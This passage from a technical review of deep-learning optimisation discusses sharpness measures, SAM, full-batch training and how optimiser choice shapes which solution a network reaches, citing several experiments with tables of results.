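The best measure of sharpness can also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a model in which each input feature's coefficient is a product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The coefficients (3, 0, 0) have a sum of 3 and a maximum of 3, while (2, 2, 2) have a sum of 6 and a maximum of 2. The first set, which suits tasks where few features matter, is therefore flatter by the average measure, and the second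 is flatter by the worst-case measure.

Researchers continue to propose new measures of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* reports that its measure correlates strongly with generalisation. Such a correlation would make the measure useful for comparing models, but would not show that lowering it improves them.

### A task where flat solutions can memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a task simple enough that they could describe its flattest solutions exactly. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples of 30 values each.

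The researchers measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained with SAM on one example at a time, which favours a low trace. The table compares four versions of the network. The two normalisation layers, which rescale the neurons' outputs, are simplified forms of standard layers.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
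| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Bias terms allow the network to memorise. Without them, each neuron responds to about half of all possible inputs, but a neuron with a bias can respond to a single training example and output zero for everything else. A network with one such neuron per example fits the training data perfectly without learning anything about other inputs.

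This memorising network is as flat as any solution can be. With squared loss, the trace at a perfect fit is twice the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Wen and colleagues proved that, for networks with bias terms and inputs with d values, this average is at least 2√(d + 1). The trace is therefore at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. The memorising network reaches this minimum, and so does a four-neuron network that computes the correct rule for every input, so we cannot tell them apart by their sharpness.

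The experiment with bias terms is direct evidence that making a network flatter can make it generalise worse. SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution did much worse on new inputs, and SAM's performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs.

With layer normalisation, memorising solutions are again among the flattest, yet SAM reached almost perfect accuracy on new inputs. Something besides the final trace must have led training to the right solution. The researchers do not know what it was. It could be the starting point, the shape of the loss along the training path or another bias of SAM.

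These results show that an optimiser which lowers sharpness may succeed, but its success does not by itself prove that lower sharpness was the cause. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so the results do not show how often flat solutions memorise in practice.

### Training without batch noise

An image classifier can do as well without gradient noise, which is the usual explanation for why SGD finds flat solutions. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step. After they made several changes to the training, the network performed as well as one trained with SGD.

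| Training method | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 95.70 |
| Full dataset, SGD's settings | 75.42 |
| Longer training with a different schedule | 87.36 |
| Also limiting the length of the gradient | 93.85 |
| Also a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 95.54 |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 95.68 |

Most of the original gap came from poor optimisation. SGD took 117,000 steps, while the first full-dataset run took 300. Training on the full dataset for 3,000 steps and limiting the gradient brought the accuracy to within 2 percentage points of SGD's.

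The penalty closed the remaining gap. It divides the data into fixed blocks and adds

(η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_block‖²

to the loss, where η is the learning rate. Earlier work had shown that SGD with steps of ordinary size behaves roughly as if its loss included this term. The penalty therefore reproduces part of SGD's implicit bias explicitly, with no randomness in the choice of batches.

These runs still cropped and mirrored the images at random. To remove that source of noise too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of the dataset before training and kept them fixed. Accuracy was 95.11% when each step used the full dataset and 95.20% with SGD on the same copies.

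So a network does not need noise-driven drift to generalise well on this task. SGD may still rely on noise in ordinary training, because a mechanism can matter even when a penalty can replace it. The experiment is also not evidence against flatness, since plots of the loss along a random direction showed that the changes made the full-dataset network flatter, much like the SGD network. Because the penalty was applied throughout training, the results do not show when either bias matters.

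### SAM and the features that SGD neglects

SAM may also improve networks by changing which features they learn. Networks often rely on the predictive feature that is easiest to learn, and learn other useful features poorly. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested whether SAM reduces this tendency.

They used datasets in which two features both predict the label. After training a network, they fitted a new linear classifier to its internal representation, on data in which the two features were unrelated. The new classifier's error shows how well the network represents each feature. The table gives the error for the harder feature, averaged over four seeds.

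| Dataset | Harder feature | SGD error (%) | SAM error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | Background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST (objects paired with digits) | Object | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST (clothes paired with digits) | Clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

The improvement is clear for CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST but no larger than the variation between seeds for the other two. On CelebA, SAM improved the representation much more than it improved the ordinary test error, which fell only from 4.7% to 4.3%.

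SAM's uphill step explains the effect. An example's influence on the gradient is 1/(1 + e^q), where q is again positive and large when the network is confidently right. If the easy feature contributes 4 to q and the harder one contributes 0.5, the example's influence is 0.011. If the uphill step halves the easy feature's contribution, the influence rises to 0.076. Examples that the network already classifies correctly using the easy feature therefore affect the gradient more, and the network can learn the harder feature from them.

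The uphill step also reduces the output weight of the easy feature more than that of the harder one. Because each feature's gradient is multiplied by its output weight, the harder feature gets a larger share of the update. In a small artificial task, Springer and colleagues found that either effect alone improved the harder feature, and that the two together matched a simplified version of SAM.

The reweighting could begin as soon as training switches to SAM. When the researchers compared SAM and SGD steps at the parameters of a network trained with SGD, SAM spread influence more evenly across the examples. But learning a feature takes many steps, and five final epochs provide only about 2,000, at a low learning rate. The CelebA networks trained for only 20 epochs, but they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and so may already have represented both features.

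A few late epochs may therefore be enough to change how a network uses its existing features, but not to learn new ones. Fitting new linear classifiers just before and after a late switch to SAM would test this. If the switch improves test accuracy but leaves the classifiers' error for each feature unchanged, it has probably changed only how the network combines the features.

The feature account also does not easily explain the reverse switch. Zhou and colleagues found that most of SAM's benefit disappeared when SGD finished the run. If the benefit came from well-learned features, SGD would have to damage or neglect them, and it is not obvious why it would. A return to sharper regions explains the lost benefit more directly, though this does not show that sharpness itself causes the errors.

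### Different predictions at equal error

Test error may also miss differences caused by choices made late in training. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much the prices of large US stocks would fluctuate the next day. They compared the forecasts on 564,795 held-out observations.

After correction for multiple comparisons, 59 of the 66 pairs of configurations showed no significant difference in average error. Their forecasts differed more. In one test, networks of each kind started from identical weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so only the training recipe differed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as forecasts from repeated runs of one optimiser. The exception was the comparison of Adam with Muon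 on a transformer.

The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. Such differences can affect decisions. When the researchers built portfolios from the forecasts, the amount of trading varied by up to 58%, although risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar.

The learning rate and weight decay also differed between optimisers, because the researchers tuned them separately for each one. The task is unusually noisy, and a simple linear model had a lower average error than every neural network. On tasks with more predictable answers, there may be less room for the predictions of networks with equal error to differ.

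Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in image classifiers. Strengthening Adam's rescaling changed which CIFAR-100 images were hardest for the network. Stronger rescaling reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the worst ones, a change that may not show up in average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues trained language models on artificial text generated from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible pretraining loss. They trained one model normally and another with an extra objective designed to make it worse at later tasks. Both had a pretraining loss of 3.20, but on one later task the normal model scored 55.7% and the other 50.2%. The trace of the Hessian was 8.0 for the normal model and 19.3 for the other.

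Flatness also increased with performance within single runs. After the pretraining loss had stopped improving, the trace kept falling while accuracy on later tasks rose, by 1.6% on one dataset and 4.0% on another. This is some of the best evidence that late training can affect accuracy on later tasks without changing the pretraining loss. But longer training and the harmful objective could each have changed the models' representations directly, and the trace could have changed as a result.

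Liu and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer transformer filling in missing brackets, the flattest perfect solution counts unmatched brackets, so a later task that needs this count becomes easy. Other perfect solutions use random features that do not transfer. Flatness picks out the useful solution here but not in the network with bias terms, so whether it helps depends on the model and the task.

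### Choosing an optimiser for the solution it reaches

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimisers for properties such as sparsity and resistance to forgetting, even if this makes training somewhat slower. Their experiments are small. In one, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two classes at a time. It did well only on the last pair it had seen when trained with Adam, but kept some of its ability on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, which accounts for how weights interact. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

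They also describe an optimiser that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as fast as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small, and developers can later delete many of them. This bias acts only while the weights are moving, so switching to this optimiser at an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero, would change nothing. SAM, by contrast, can make the same minimum unstable.

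Pascanu and colleagues accept that developers can often build the desired property into the network's design instead of relying on the optimiser. But they point out that the design of a large pretrained model is already fixed. Anyone fine-tuning it can still choose the optimiser.
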